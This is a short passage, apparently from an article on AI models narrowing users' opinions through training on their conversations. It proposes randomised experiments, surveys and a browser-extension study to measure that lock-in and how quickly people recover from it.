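AI companies could provide the best evidence by randomly assigning large groups of users to models trained with or without recent conversations. Surveys could then track users' opinions, rather than the subjects they mention, over several generations of models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run smaller experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers would also have to break the feedback loop for some users and measure how long their opinions took to diverge again, to find out how easily people could undo the narrowing. There would be much less reason to worry about lock-in if recovery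 took a few months however long people had used the models, but waiting to intervene would be risky if recovery took longer after each new generation.
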